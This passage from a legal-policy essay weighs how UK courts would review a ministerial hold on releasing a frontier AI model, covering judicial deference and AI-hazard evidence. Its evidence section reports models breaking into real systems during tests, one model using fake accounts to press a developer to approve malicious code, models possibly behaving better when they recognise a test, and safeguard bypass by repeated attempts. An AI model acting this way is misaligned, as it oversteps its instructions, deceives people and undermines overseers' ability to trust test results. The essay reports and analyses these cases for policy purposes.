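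The judge could also suspend the hold for paid access only, provided the developer promised the court that it would keep the weights private, leave the safeguards on and switch the service off if it lost at trial. This would protect most of the developer's income while preventing the release of the weights, which nobody could reverse. Customers might still get past the safeguards in the weeks before trial, and the government would need to say how likely that was.

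The developer and the minister would both have to prepare before the hold was ordered. The judges in *Dolan* seriously doubted that the claimants had sued promptly enough, even though they had met the three-month limit, because the case "called for very quick action indeed". A developer would need to file its claim within days. The minister would have to defend the hold almost as quickly, before AISI had finished any new tests, so the evidence on file when the order was signed might be the only evidence that counted.

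## How far courts defer to expert regulators and ministers

A judge deciding whether to suspend a release hold might have a few hours to read AISI's test results, no technical training and no way to rerun the tests. Judges in this position give some weight to the decision-maker's view, which lawyers call deference. One reason to defer is that the decision-maker may have expertise the judge lacks. A separate reason is that it may have democratic responsibility, meaning that it answers to Parliament and voters if the decision turns out badly.

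Expertise and election are reasons to defer on different questions. Suppose an engineer tells a council that an old bridge has a one-in-500 chance of collapsing in the next year. The council closes it, and a haulage firm whose lorries must now drive an extra 20 miles challenges the closure in court. The judge should give weight to the engineer on the size of the risk, and to the councillors on whether avoiding it is worth the detour. The engineer's training doesn't qualify her to decide how much inconvenience the town should accept for safety. If the councillors had announced without evidence that the chance was one in five, the fact that they were elected would give the judge no reason to believe them.

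Lord Hoffmann gave two reasons for courts to defer to ministers on national security in *Home Secretary v Rehman* (2001), a deportation case. Ministers have information and experience that judges lack, and he thought the public could accept such serious decisions only from "persons whom the people have elected and whom they can remove". Mrs Justice Farbey quoted that passage in the High Court's *LetterOne v SSBEIS* (2024). With a release hold, AISI would have most of the expertise, while the minister would have the democratic responsibility.

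### Predictions and past events

The Home Secretary wanted to deport Shafiq Ur Rehman, a Pakistani imam, for allegedly supporting an Islamist group fighting in Kashmir. A specialist tribunal allowed his appeal because the government had not proved the allegations. The House of Lords held that the tribunal had asked the wrong question. Lord Slynn said that if ministers rely on a person's specific past acts, they should prove that those acts probably happened. But whether the person will be dangerous is a matter of judgment, and ministers can take precautions without waiting for harm.

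Lord Hoffmann added that nobody can assess a future risk by taking the allegations one at a time and discarding each one that falls short of proof. Arithmetic supports him if the allegations are independent. Suppose four allegations about a man each have a 40% chance of being true, and any one of them, if true, would make him dangerous. Each is probably false, but the chance that at least one is true is 87%. If all four instead come from one informant who is either honest or lying, the chance is still 40%.

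In the invented case, the testers' records can prove or disprove that the model broke into the simulated network in three attempts out of ten, because that is a claim about the past. The claim that criminals would use the model to break into a hospital is a prediction. The developer would usually do better to challenge the facts. If the records showed that a tester had given the model a password by mistake, the minister's prediction would lose most of its support, however experienced the people who made it.

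Lord Carlile's case shows how hard it is to challenge a government's prediction of harm. Maryam Rajavi, an Iranian dissident living in Paris, had been barred from Britain since 1997. In December 2010 Lord Carlile and two other peers asked the Home Secretary to let her in to address meetings at Westminster (UKSC Blog, *New Judgment*, 2014). The Home Secretary refused on Foreign Office advice that Iran might retaliate against British people and interests. The peers argued that the refusal breached freedom of expression. Some impressive witnesses for the peers, including a former Home Secretary, thought the government's fears were at best exaggerated (UKSC Blog, *Case Comment*).

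The Supreme Court ruled against them by four to one. It held that rejecting the Foreign Office's assessment of the risks would take judges beyond their proper role, as New Law Journal's *Immigration* (2015) reports. Lord Sumption thought a court can judge only whether some predictions, especially political ones, are rational, because nobody can test whether they are correct. Lord Kerr, who dissented, accepted that the government was better at predicting how Iran would react. But he thought judges were at least as able to decide how much it matters that members of Parliament can hear a peaceful dissident in their own building.

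Lord Kerr's distinction seems right, and a developer could use it. The minister's advisers may well know more than a judge about what hackers will do next year, but that doesn't make them better at judging how much a small company should have to lose. The developer could also argue that some predictions are easy to test. Judges defer to a forecast of Iran's behaviour because no experiment could settle it in advance. If a tester could find out in an afternoon whether the model's safeguards stop the attack, judges have much less reason to defer to a minister's prediction.

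### Pesticides and salmon

The Court of Appeal has twice told High Court judges not to decide scientific disputes, although these can look more suitable for a judge because there are data to examine.

Georgina Downs, who lived beside regularly sprayed farmland in West Sussex, argued that the government's safety tests for pesticides did not protect people like her. The tests assumed that a bystander was briefly exposed to the spray, but her neighbours breathed it in year after year. In 2005 the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution had recommended more precaution, including an unsprayed strip beside homes. The Advisory Committee on Pesticides, which advised ministers under an Act of Parliament, disagreed with much of the Commission's reasoning.

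Mr Justice Collins ruled for Downs in 2008, saying there was solid evidence that residents had suffered harm. The Court of Appeal reversed his decision in *Downs v Environment Secretary* (2009) because he had relied on his own evaluation of the science instead of asking whether the government had made a clear error in choosing between the two groups of experts. The appeal judges did not decide which group was right. A developer who found an eminent panel to say that AISI had exaggerated the danger would face the same difficulty as Downs, provided the minister had considered the panel's view.

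The second case concerned Mr Mott, who had caught salmon in the Severn Estuary since 1975 with a putcher rank, a set of conical baskets that trap fish returning from the sea. He said he caught about 600 a year and sold them for around £100 each. In 2012 the Environment Agency limited him to 30, to protect the salmon of the River Wye. It relied on a University of Exeter report about which rivers the estuary's fish were heading for. Mott disputed the findings and hired a professor from Auckland to examine them.

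The High Court judge did his own calculations and held that the report gave the Agency no reasonable basis to think the baskets had a material effect on the Wye. The Court of Appeal disagreed in 2016. According to Estates Gazette's *R (on the application of Mott) v Environment Agency*, the court held that judges should not check the accuracy of calculations based on scientific models or substitute their own view where scientists disagree, and should be especially slow to reject an expert regulator's prediction. UK Human Rights Blog's *A1P1 and public policy* (2016) calls this an "enhanced margin of appreciation" for decisions based on expert technical evidence.

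The Agency was partly to blame for the judge's calculations, because it had not answered Mott's criticisms of the figures in the report. The Court of Appeal said a regulator must explain to the court how the science relates to its decision. A court can still reject a regulator's expert evidence if it has good reason. Landmark Chambers' *Court of Appeal rules on application of Natural England's nutrient neutrality guidance* quotes a later judgment that gives "some conspicuous factual or scientific error" as an example of such a reason. If AISI based a report on the wrong version of a model, that would probably be such an error.

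Mott lost the argument about the science but won his case because the catch limit interfered with his property. Both lower courts had agreed with him on the property point, the only one to reach the UK Supreme Court in *R v Environment Agency* (2018). The Agency had limited every fishery to roughly the average catch of the least productive one. Some of the other fisheries had 50 baskets or fewer, and Mott said their owners fished as a hobby. He had 650 baskets and no other job. At £100 a fish, his income before costs would fall from £60,000 a year to £3,000.

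The Supreme Court held that the limit was close to taking his property away, and that the Agency had not considered how the limit would affect his livelihood. The Agency could have avoided a breach by paying compensation. In each of three earlier seasons, it had paid the tenants of the fishery between £30,000 and £35,000 not to fish. Lord Carnwath called the case exceptional, and said that courts should give weight to a regulator's view of the fair balance if the regulator has properly considered that balance.

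The court deferred to the Agency on the number of salmon because the Agency had studied it, but not on the effect on Mott, which the Agency had not studied. A minister who delayed every new frontier model by 60 days could make the same mistake by failing to consider the effect on a small company with only one product. An official could address this by writing a page or two about that effect before the minister decides, which would give a judge an assessment to defer to.

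The Court of Appeal gave its warning about science in *Mott* while deciding whether the Agency had been irrational. In the plain packaging case, Mr Justice Green had to apply proportionality, and he examined the rival experts' methods much more closely. A developer who can rely on Convention rights may therefore persuade the judge to look harder at AISI's evidence than the judges in *Mott* thought proper, though not to rerun the tests.

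### Economic regulators

Competition cases are a more useful guide to how much work a regulator must do before courts defer to it. In 2008 the Competition Commission, which then investigated markets that were not working well, recommended a new planning test for supermarkets. It would have stopped a chain that already dominated an area from opening another large store there. Tesco challenged the recommendation in the Competition Appeal Tribunal, a specialist court that had to apply judicial review principles.

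Tesco won in 2009 because the Competition Commission had not properly considered what shoppers would lose if its proposed competition test blocked a store they wanted and no rival opened one instead. The Competition Appeal Tribunal said that a regulator needs to investigate in more depth if its remedy is more intrusive, far-reaching or uncertain in its effect. The Commission then did the extra analysis and repeated its recommendation later that year.

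In 2012 the tribunal applied this rule to the airport company BAA, which the Commission had told to sell Stansted. BAA lost, even though few remedies are more intrusive than a forced sale. The Commission had investigated the airports at length, and had reconsidered the question after the government decided against new runways in south-east England.

Under the same approach, a minister could probably order a two-week hold after fairly simple analysis, but would need much more analysis to order a year-long one. The rule also treats uncertainty about effects as a reason to investigate, so a regulator cannot simply assert it. For a release hold, that means asking network operators and customers about the delay, as well as testing the model.

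In *British Telecommunications v Telefónica O2* (2014), the telecoms regulator Ofcom had refused to allow new charges because it could not tell whether they would leave consumers better or worse off. BT charged mobile companies for connecting their customers' calls to numbers such as those starting 0845. Under its new scheme, a mobile company paid BT more if it charged its own customers more for these calls. This might have persuaded mobile companies to cut their prices, or they might have recovered the money by raising other prices.

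The tribunal allowed BT's appeal, the Court of Appeal restored Ofcom's decision, and the Supreme Court ruled for BT. BT's contracts allowed it to change its prices, and the law Ofcom was applying aimed to encourage competition. Lord Sumption thought that blocking a commercial change merely because it might harm consumers took precaution too far. Ofcom's expertise did not help it much, because Ofcom had concluded that it did not know whether consumers would be harmed.

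A developer would surely cite this case, since releasing a product is also a commercial change that is lawful unless somebody has the power to stop it. But the decision depended on the legislation, and by using the word "may" in the invented Act, Parliament would already have decided that some uncertainty should count against the developer. Higher phone bills are also much less serious than a cyberattack on a hospital. The case would help the developer more if an existing regulator tried to delay a model under a general duty to protect consumers. BT could also appeal on the merits, so the tribunal could disagree with Ofcom's judgment. Parliament replaced that kind of appeal with judicial review principles in 2017.

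### LetterOne and national security

Judges defer most to decisions about national security. LetterOne's case is perhaps the closest of these to a release hold. The minister ordered the sale of Upp in case its ultimate owners came under Russian pressure and used their influence to expose customers' data or disrupt the broadband network. Nobody alleged that Upp or LetterOne had done any of this. In December 2020, before LetterOne bought the company, a senior official had said she could not imagine the government intervening.

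Farbey held that the minister did not have to wait to see whether Russia would apply pressure. Under the Act, the minister had to find that a risk to national security had probably arisen, which is much easier than finding that harm will probably occur. Someone can be almost certain that a risk exists and still think there is only a 2% chance of harm. LetterOne accepted that there was a risk, so the judge mainly had to decide whether a forced sale was a lawful response to it. An AI developer challenging a hold would be unlikely to concede that its model posed a risk.

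LetterOne argued that the judge should not defer at all, because the officials who managed the case admitted that they had no expertise in how an owner could exploit a broadband network. Its lawyers also argued that a junior official was unqualified, citing his career history, which they had found online. Farbey called that search "frivolous and vexatious". She replied that no team of officials can be expert in everything, but officials, unlike a court, can consult specialists across government. She also relied on democratic responsibility, because the Business Secretary had made the decision personally after three other Secretaries of State had given their assessments.

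The main specialists were at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. LetterOne had offered a package of milder measures, and officials developed a version that limited access to information and required regular audits and government approval of directors. Two NCSC experts, with 40 years' experience between them, reviewed this version and concluded that it did not reduce the risks "in any meaningful way". Full-fibre cables might stay in use for 30 years, and the government would have to trust the audits throughout.

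This is good evidence that the government considered a real alternative. But LetterOne saw only a short summary of the experts' work, which government lawyers had drafted and another judge had approved. The court refused to order disclosure of the underlying documents. According to the official assessment of the remedies, the milder package "would provide limited mitigation, to varying extents", which is not quite the same as no meaningful reduction. Farbey also saw secret evidence, which security-cleared lawyers could challenge on LetterOne's behalf, so her conclusion may have had more support than the public judgment shows. A developer in the same position would find it hard to tell whether the experts had made a mistake.

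LetterOne got permission to appeal only on compensation, not on whether the sale was necessary, and lost in the Court of Appeal in *L1T FM Holdings Limited v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2025). Lord Justice Singh said that, after *Shvidler*, a court assessing proportionality must give "special weight" to the judgment of a decision-maker with special competence, for example in national security. He added that Parliament, as well as ministers, is entitled to a wide margin, because it had chosen not to include a compensation scheme in the Act. Law360's *LetterOne Says UK Must Compensate It For Forced Sale* reports that LetterOne has since argued its further appeal in the Supreme Court.

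The government also won the next case under the Act, in July 2025, when two judges dismissed a challenge by FTDI Holding to another forced sale. Zar, in *Procedural flaw under the National Security and Investment Act regime*, calls it the second substantive judgment on these powers. The government has won both, but two cases are too few to show the limits of the courts' deference.

A minister would therefore have a strong reason to describe a hold as a national security measure. That description is more apt for a model that can attack power stations than for one that gives bad medical advice. A judge would probably look at the actual danger as well as the label, and might defer less if the main concern was ordinary consumer protection.

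### The dispute about deference

Legal scholars disagree about whether this deference is justified. Aileen Kavanagh, in *Defending Deference in Public Law and Constitutional Theory* (2010), treats deference as a matter of how much weight judges give to someone else's judgment. A judge can take a minister's opinion seriously without promising to follow it, as a patient can with a doctor's. She argues that judges owe every decision-maker a little deference, but should give a lot only for good reasons, such as the decision-maker's greater expertise. Jeff King, in *Institutional Approaches to Judicial Restraint* (2008), similarly wants judges to work from stated factors, including expertise and democratic legitimacy, instead of declaring whole subjects off limits.

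Trevor Allan argues in *Human Rights and Judicial Review* (2006) that a separate doctrine of deference is either empty or harmful, because a judge applying proportionality already has to consider the government's evidence and reasons. If those are good, the government wins without any deference, so deference only changes the outcome when they are bad, by letting the government win because of who it is. Cora Chan argues in *Deference, Expertise and Information-Gathering Powers* (2013) that judges should try to fill gaps in their own knowledge before they defer. An English court can, for instance, order disclosure or sit with an expert assessor.

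Allan's argument is hard to answer when the government's reasons are fully available, but judges often have to decide while unsure how good those reasons are. Suppose a judge has read both sides' reports on a model and can't tell whether its safeguards would hold, but AISI, which has tested hundreds of similar safeguards, thinks they would fail. It would be odd for the judge to give AISI's opinion no extra weight.

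Chan's criticism applies better to LetterOne's case. The conclusion of the government's experts helped persuade the judge, though LetterOne could not see most of their reasoning. Farbey remarked that fair balance and rationality differed little in practice, which is close to what critics of deference fear. The trouble with Chan's solution is that appointing an assessor and exchanging technical documents could easily take longer than a 60-day hold. For such a short order, it would be more practical to make the minister disclose AISI's reasoning at the start, with as few redactions as security allows.

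### How much weight AISI's view would carry

AISI's expertise is mostly in the hazard. Its testers can measure how often a model breaks into a network, but they know less about how quickly hospitals repair their computers or how much business a developer would lose during a delay. A judge might accept AISI's view of the model and still want evidence from the NCSC or network operators about what a delay would achieve. In LetterOne's case, the specialists had reviewed the remedies as well as the danger.

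AISI also has no statutory role, which could matter because the Court of Appeal in *Mott* spoke of deferring to an expert decision-maker "assigned the task by statute" (quoted in HCR Law's *R (Mott) v Environment Agency*). But if an Act gave a minister the power to order a hold, the minister could probably rely on AISI's expertise much as the Business Secretary relied on the NCSC's in LetterOne, where the NCSC was not the statutory decision-maker either. Parliament could strengthen AISI's position by making it unlawful for the minister to order a hold without first obtaining its advice.

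AISI's dependence on developers is a more serious weakness. The minister in LetterOne's case could demand information and summon witnesses, whereas AISI can only ask, and the developer will usually know more about its own model. If AISI had the model for four days and the developer's own team tested it for four months, a judge might reasonably wonder whose expertise was greater. A developer that had refused AISI more time would probably get little sympathy from a judge if it then complained that the tests were too short. But because cooperation is voluntary, the judge could not treat the refusal as proof that the model was dangerous.

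This dependence could also make a warning from AISI more convincing. AISI needs to stay on good terms with developers to keep its early access to their models, so it has a reason not to exaggerate risks. A reassuring report deserves more suspicion, because the need for access might have discouraged AISI from being blunt.

The minister might also decide against AISI's advice. How much a judge should then defer depends on what they disagree about.

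| AISI's advice | Minister's decision | Does expertise support it? | Does democratic responsibility support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger is serious | Hold | Yes | Yes |
| The danger is small | Hold | No, unless other experts disagree with AISI | Yes, if the minister thinks even a small danger is too much |
| The danger is serious | No hold | No, unless other experts disagree with AISI | Yes, if the minister thinks the benefits are worth it |
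| AISI could not test the model | Hold | Only a little | Yes, if the Act allows a hold on so little evidence |

Suppose AISI estimates a 2% chance of a serious attack if the company releases the model now. If the minister accepts that estimate and decides the risk is too high, a judge should be slow to disagree. But if the minister puts the chance at 40%, the judge would want to know the basis for that figure. UK courts have no general rule like the one in *Pfizer*, which requires scientific reasons for rejecting scientists' findings. Without such reasons, though, the minister could claim little deference based on AISI's expertise and would have to rely on democratic responsibility alone, which does not help in estimating a probability.

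## The evidence about AI hazards that a court would be shown

A minister who puts the chance of a serious attack at 40% needs a source for that figure. By December 2026 there was plenty of published evidence, including laboratory tests, real incidents, outside reviews of developers and official forecasts. Nearly all of it is about the hazard rather than what a delay would achieve.

### How evidence reaches the judge

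Both sides give the judge written statements with the main documents attached. Unlike in an ordinary commercial dispute, neither side automatically has to hand over the rest of its files. The court relies on the duty of candour, and orders further disclosure only if it needs more to decide the case fairly.

That is more likely when the dispute is about proportionality. The House of Lords said so in *Tweed v Parades Commission* (2006), in which an Orangeman challenged restrictions on a march in Northern Ireland. Lord Bingham added that a public body should normally produce the document it relied on, since "any summary, however conscientiously and skilfully made, may distort". The developer in the invented case could therefore ask for the AISI report behind the minister's four-page summary.

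The developer owes a duty of candour too. A company that asks for judicial review has to disclose the facts that matter to its claim, including the unhelpful ones. If its own staff had got past the safeguards last month, it would have to disclose that alongside any statement that the safeguards work.

Judges restrict expert evidence in judicial review. In *R (Law Society) v Lord Chancellor* (2018), the High Court explained that it seldom needs experts because it is not deciding whether the decision was right. An expert may explain technical terms or point out a technical mistake that a layperson would miss. But an alleged mistake does not make the decision irrational if competent experts could reasonably disagree about whether it is one. The Law Society won by exposing faults in the statistics behind a cut to lawyers' fees. Proportionality review allows more expert evidence, and experts wrote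 30 reports for the plain packaging case.

Because cross-examination is rare, a judge faced with two conflicting statements tends to accept the public body's version unless other evidence shows that it can't be right. In 2001 the Court of Appeal made an exception and let lawyers for a patient at Broadmoor, a high-security hospital, cross-examine the doctors, because a judge could not otherwise decide whether forcing treatment on him would breach his rights. A developer could ask to question AISI's lead tester on the same basis, but lost sales are a much weaker reason to allow cross-examination than forced treatment.

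Some test results would be too dangerous to publish, since a full account of how a model broke into a network could help someone repeat the attack. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, a court can hold a closed hearing if disclosing the material would damage national security. The developer and its lawyers have to leave. A special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer, stays to represent the developer's interests, but normally can't discuss the secret material with the developer after seeing it. This is a serious handicap in a technical case, because the engineers who built the model are the people most likely to spot a mistake in the test.

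Secret evidence sometimes matters less than the government suggests. In *Bank Mellat*, the Supreme Court agreed to look at a secret judgment from the lower court and found nothing in it that affected its reasoning. In a later case involving the same bank, decided in 2015, the Court of Appeal held that the Treasury had to disclose enough of its case for the bank to answer it. A developer would ask for the same disclosure, and the minister would struggle to explain why telling a company how its own model had behaved would be dangerous.

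Trade secrets do not justify a closed hearing unless disclosing them would also damage national security. Judges usually protect them with a confidentiality ring, which lets only named lawyers and experts read a document.

### Capability tests

A capability test measures what a model can do when somebody sets it a task. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports much stronger results than the three successes in ten in the invented case. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that a security firm helped to build it and the NCSC helped to review its defences. The testers gave each model access to the network and the single goal of taking control of the research department's systems,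 and nobody helped the models after that.

GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

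A model that succeeds in twelve runs out of twelve may still fail sometimes. If its true success rate on this network were 78%, it would have about a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row, so a careful expert would say only that the true rate is probably above 78%. More runs would narrow the range, but they would not show a judge how the model would perform on a different network.

AISI listed many reasons why results outside the simulation might be different. It had disabled the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection, but no person or AI was responding to the attack. One of the built-in defences was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The network was also small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most companies use. A configuration error gave the models an easier start than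 AISI had intended.

The developer's lawyers would read that list to the judge. The minister's lawyers would reply that some of the test's limits could make it understate the danger. AISI noted that the models might do better with a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guiding them, and it did not measure how much they could help a human attacker.

Other testers have looked at some of the gaps. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that attackers using the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but reports no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". AISI also describes Zero Energy as hardened, so the two seem to use the word differently, and a judge would need to ask what each meant. Irregular also measured evasion, which is more relevant to a network that people are monitoring. Although GPT-6 Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at breaking in,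 it scored 52% on evasion against the older model's 51%.

The main figures on safeguards come from the developer. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of tests that try to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Attackers can try again, though, and if every attempt were independent, somebody who tried 20 times would get through at least once 83% of the time. That figure shows why a judge should ask what happens after the first refusal, but it is not a forecast, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

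Scores can also depend heavily on which questions the testers choose. The consultancy noze's blog post *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 100% on one test of exploiting software weaknesses but 39% on a version rebuilt with weaknesses from the previous three months. A minister who quoted only the first score would give the court a misleading picture.

A judge may also learn little from a high score about the most a model can do. In June METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to try to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, but the tasks were too easy. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably carry out frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on other evidence.

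OpenAI's own caution might be the most useful evidence for a minister. Its most serious cyber category, "Critical", includes models that can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in many well-protected, critical systems without human help. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said that it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. A company that had published such a statement would find it hard to argue in court that the risk was imaginary. But the statement is much weaker evidence than a finding that the model had reached the level.

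### Incidents outside the laboratory

Some models have already acted on real systems without permission. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they did.

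Anthropic's search for these incidents shows how hard it is to be sure of the total. It first scanned about 141,000 test records and found three. While gathering material for METR, it discovered a set of records that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned 481 million records, picked out 9.2 million for closer inspection and had Claude review them. It found nothing else as serious. The second search was far more thorough, but a developer's lawyers should expect a judge to ask how often Claude fails to detect its own misconduct.

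While AISI was testing Mythos 5, the model took actions outside the test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code (XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026)). AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, which was its usual practice then but no longer is.

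Other developers' models raise similar questions. When OpenAI discussed Astra's abilities before its release, it said the model had not been involved in "exploiting Hugging Face", a website where developers share AI models. That statement counts in Astra's favour, but a judge considering a hold on a different OpenAI model would want to know which models were involved and what OpenAI had changed.

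These incidents prove more than a laboratory score because they happened to real systems and left records that both sides can check. But the testers had asked the models to hack something and had removed the models' usual safeguards, so the incidents do not show how often a released model would do anything similar for an ordinary customer. They also concern a model that exceeds its instructions, which is a different danger from the criminal use that the minister in the invented case fears. A minister who relied on both dangers would need to explain each separately.

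Newer models behaved better when AISI tested them, but XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. The models may have been better trained, or they may have realised they were being tested. If they had realised, their good behaviour is weak evidence of what they would do elsewhere. This problem mostly weakens reassuring results, because a model that breaks into a network during a test can break into that network whether or not it believes it is being tested.

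Britain also has evidence of harm by human attackers. The Prime Minister told MPs on 30 November that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined, according to the Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). He added that a serious attack on the Department for Work and Pensions a few days earlier had used AI tools. Criminals are therefore already using AI, but the rise in reports may partly reflect people looking harder for signs of it, as doctors may have done with kava. The Prime Minister also did not say which models the attackers had used, so a judge could not tell from his figures how much worse a new model would make things.

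### Reviews of misalignment

A model is misaligned if it acts in ways or pursues goals that its developer did not intend. Testing for misalignment is harder than testing for ability, because a misaligned model might behave well until it has an opportunity to cause harm. Developers therefore write long arguments that the risk is low, and outsiders review them.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight claims and states a degree of confidence in each. The third is that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour without anyone noticing is "very unlikely". The report also lists weaknesses in its argument, including the possibilities that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes and that dangerous abilities appear suddenly as models grow.

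Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable of causing a catastrophe. They did not give much credit to the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

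Both sides could quote that review. The developer would emphasise that independent experts had looked at a frontier company and agreed that the danger was low. The minister would point out that the experts relied on the models' limited capabilities, and that this reason gets weaker with every more capable model. Those limits are a good reason not to worry about today's models, but they don't show whether the company's safeguards work.

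The review also had limits. Jurkovic and colleagues used only Anthropic's internal report, called their work relatively lightweight, and gave Anthropic the right to veto or redact it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. A judge would still give more weight to reviewers who could inspect the company's systems.

METR did get extensive access for a second review, on the risks of using AI to automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low. But it thought those models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. This would help a minister argue that developers can be slow to recognise their own warning signs, though METR said only that it was plausible the threshold had been crossed.

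### Forecasts and the AISI letter

The Prime Minister read to MPs from a letter of 29 November by AISI's directors. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. The directors were "highly uncertain" how far it would go. They also believed, again with high uncertainty, that AI's abilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that AISI also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems.

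The letter is good evidence that the government's own experts are worried and that ministers know it. It is weak evidence for a particular hold, because the passages the Prime Minister read give no probability or date and do not name a model, and the experts wrote "could", not "will". A minister could reasonably use the letter to explain why test results deserve serious attention, but would still need those results.

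The minister should file the letter itself, not the Prime Minister's account of it. The Bill of Rights 1689 prevents courts from questioning what people say in Parliament. Judges can read Hansard to learn a minister's reasons, but they generally won't treat a speech or a committee's conclusion as proof of a disputed fact, because the other side would not be free to challenge it. The government published the letter on its website that afternoon, so the developer could criticise it freely.

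A court might also want evidence broader than one organisation's opinion, such as the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, for which more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio reviewed the research. The report describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may choose measures that prove unnecessary or ineffective, while those that wait for stronger evidence may leave people exposed. It also warns that models have become better at telling tests from real use. The report could do for a minister some of what the Cass Review did in the puberty blockers case, by showing that someone had reviewed all the research and not just the alarming parts. But it was published before all the tests and most of the incidents described above, and it did not assess whether Britain should delay any particular model.

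### Biology trials and the sceptics

Many forecasts assume that a model would help people cause harm that they lack the skills to cause alone. Researchers can test this in a controlled trial that gives some novices a model and others only the internet.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups and asked them to carry out biology tasks in a real laboratory over the summer of 2025. Of those with AI models, 5.2% completed the central set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone. That is about four people against five, so the trial found no sign of an advantage on this measure but could easily have missed one. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. Combining the results, the researchers estimated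 that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would make AI a hindrance, to 2.62, which would more than double the chance of success.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as those without, but their participants worked on a computer and did no laboratory work. The two studies are compatible, since a person can learn the right answer on a computer and still make mistakes when handling samples.

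A minister could not honestly cite either trial as proof that a new model would help a novice make a weapon, nor could a developer cite the first as proof that it wouldn't. Both trials tested models from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. Any trial that takes months to run and analyse will likewise lag behind the newest models.

Some of the criticism most useful to a developer came from inside AISI. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield and colleagues, 2025), which several AISI staff co-wrote, compared research on "scheming" AI with the 1970s experiments that seemed to show apes learning language. It argued that both groups of researchers relied too much on striking anecdotes, lacked proper controls and were too quick to see human motives. Part of this criticism doesn't apply to the incidents of 2026, because they happened on real systems and Anthropic looked through millions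 of records instead of picking a few good stories. The warning about motives still applies, because a computer log can prove that a model created fake accounts but not that it wanted to deceive anyone in the way a person would.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expected AI to change society gradually, over decades, because people and institutions take a long time to adopt new tools, however fast the tools improve. They preferred strengthening society's defences to restricting models, partly because defenders can also use AI to find weaknesses. The jump in reported attacks in November is hard to reconcile with slow adoption, at least by criminals. It does less to weaken their argument about defence, which a developer could use to say that the minister should help hospitals repair their networks and let the model go on sale. A minister could answer that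 repairs take time, which the hold would provide, though neither side has measured how long the repairs would take.

### Evidence about what a delay would do

Little of this evidence reduces effect uncertainty, and some of it concerns harms that a release hold would not prevent, because the company could still run the model on its own computers during the hold. The Claude break-ins happened in tests, not in use by customers. The AISI letter raises concerns about companies using AI to build better AI, which they do before release. According to Anthropic's risk report, catastrophic harm from outside use is unlikely compared with harm from the company's own use. If the minister's real concern is what happens inside the company, a developer could argue that the hold is not rationally connected to it.

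The network tests are more relevant to a hold, because criminals need access to a model to misuse it. But the tests measure how well the model attacks, not how much safer anyone would be after a 60-day hold.

| Evidence | What it shows about the hazard | Hazard uncertainty that remains | What it shows about the effect of a hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's network tests | Two models can take over one well-protected network on their own | Safeguards, human defenders, other networks | Nothing directly |
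| Incidents during tests | Models have acted on real systems without permission | How often released models would do so | A hold would not have stopped them |
| Reports of AI-assisted attacks | Criminals are already using AI | Which models, and how much they helped | Attackers already have some useful tools |
| METR's reviews | Catastrophic risk from models in July was probably low | Whether anyone would notice if it rose | Almost nothing |
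| AISI's letter | The government's experts fear losing control | How likely, how soon, from which models | Nothing about a delay to one release |
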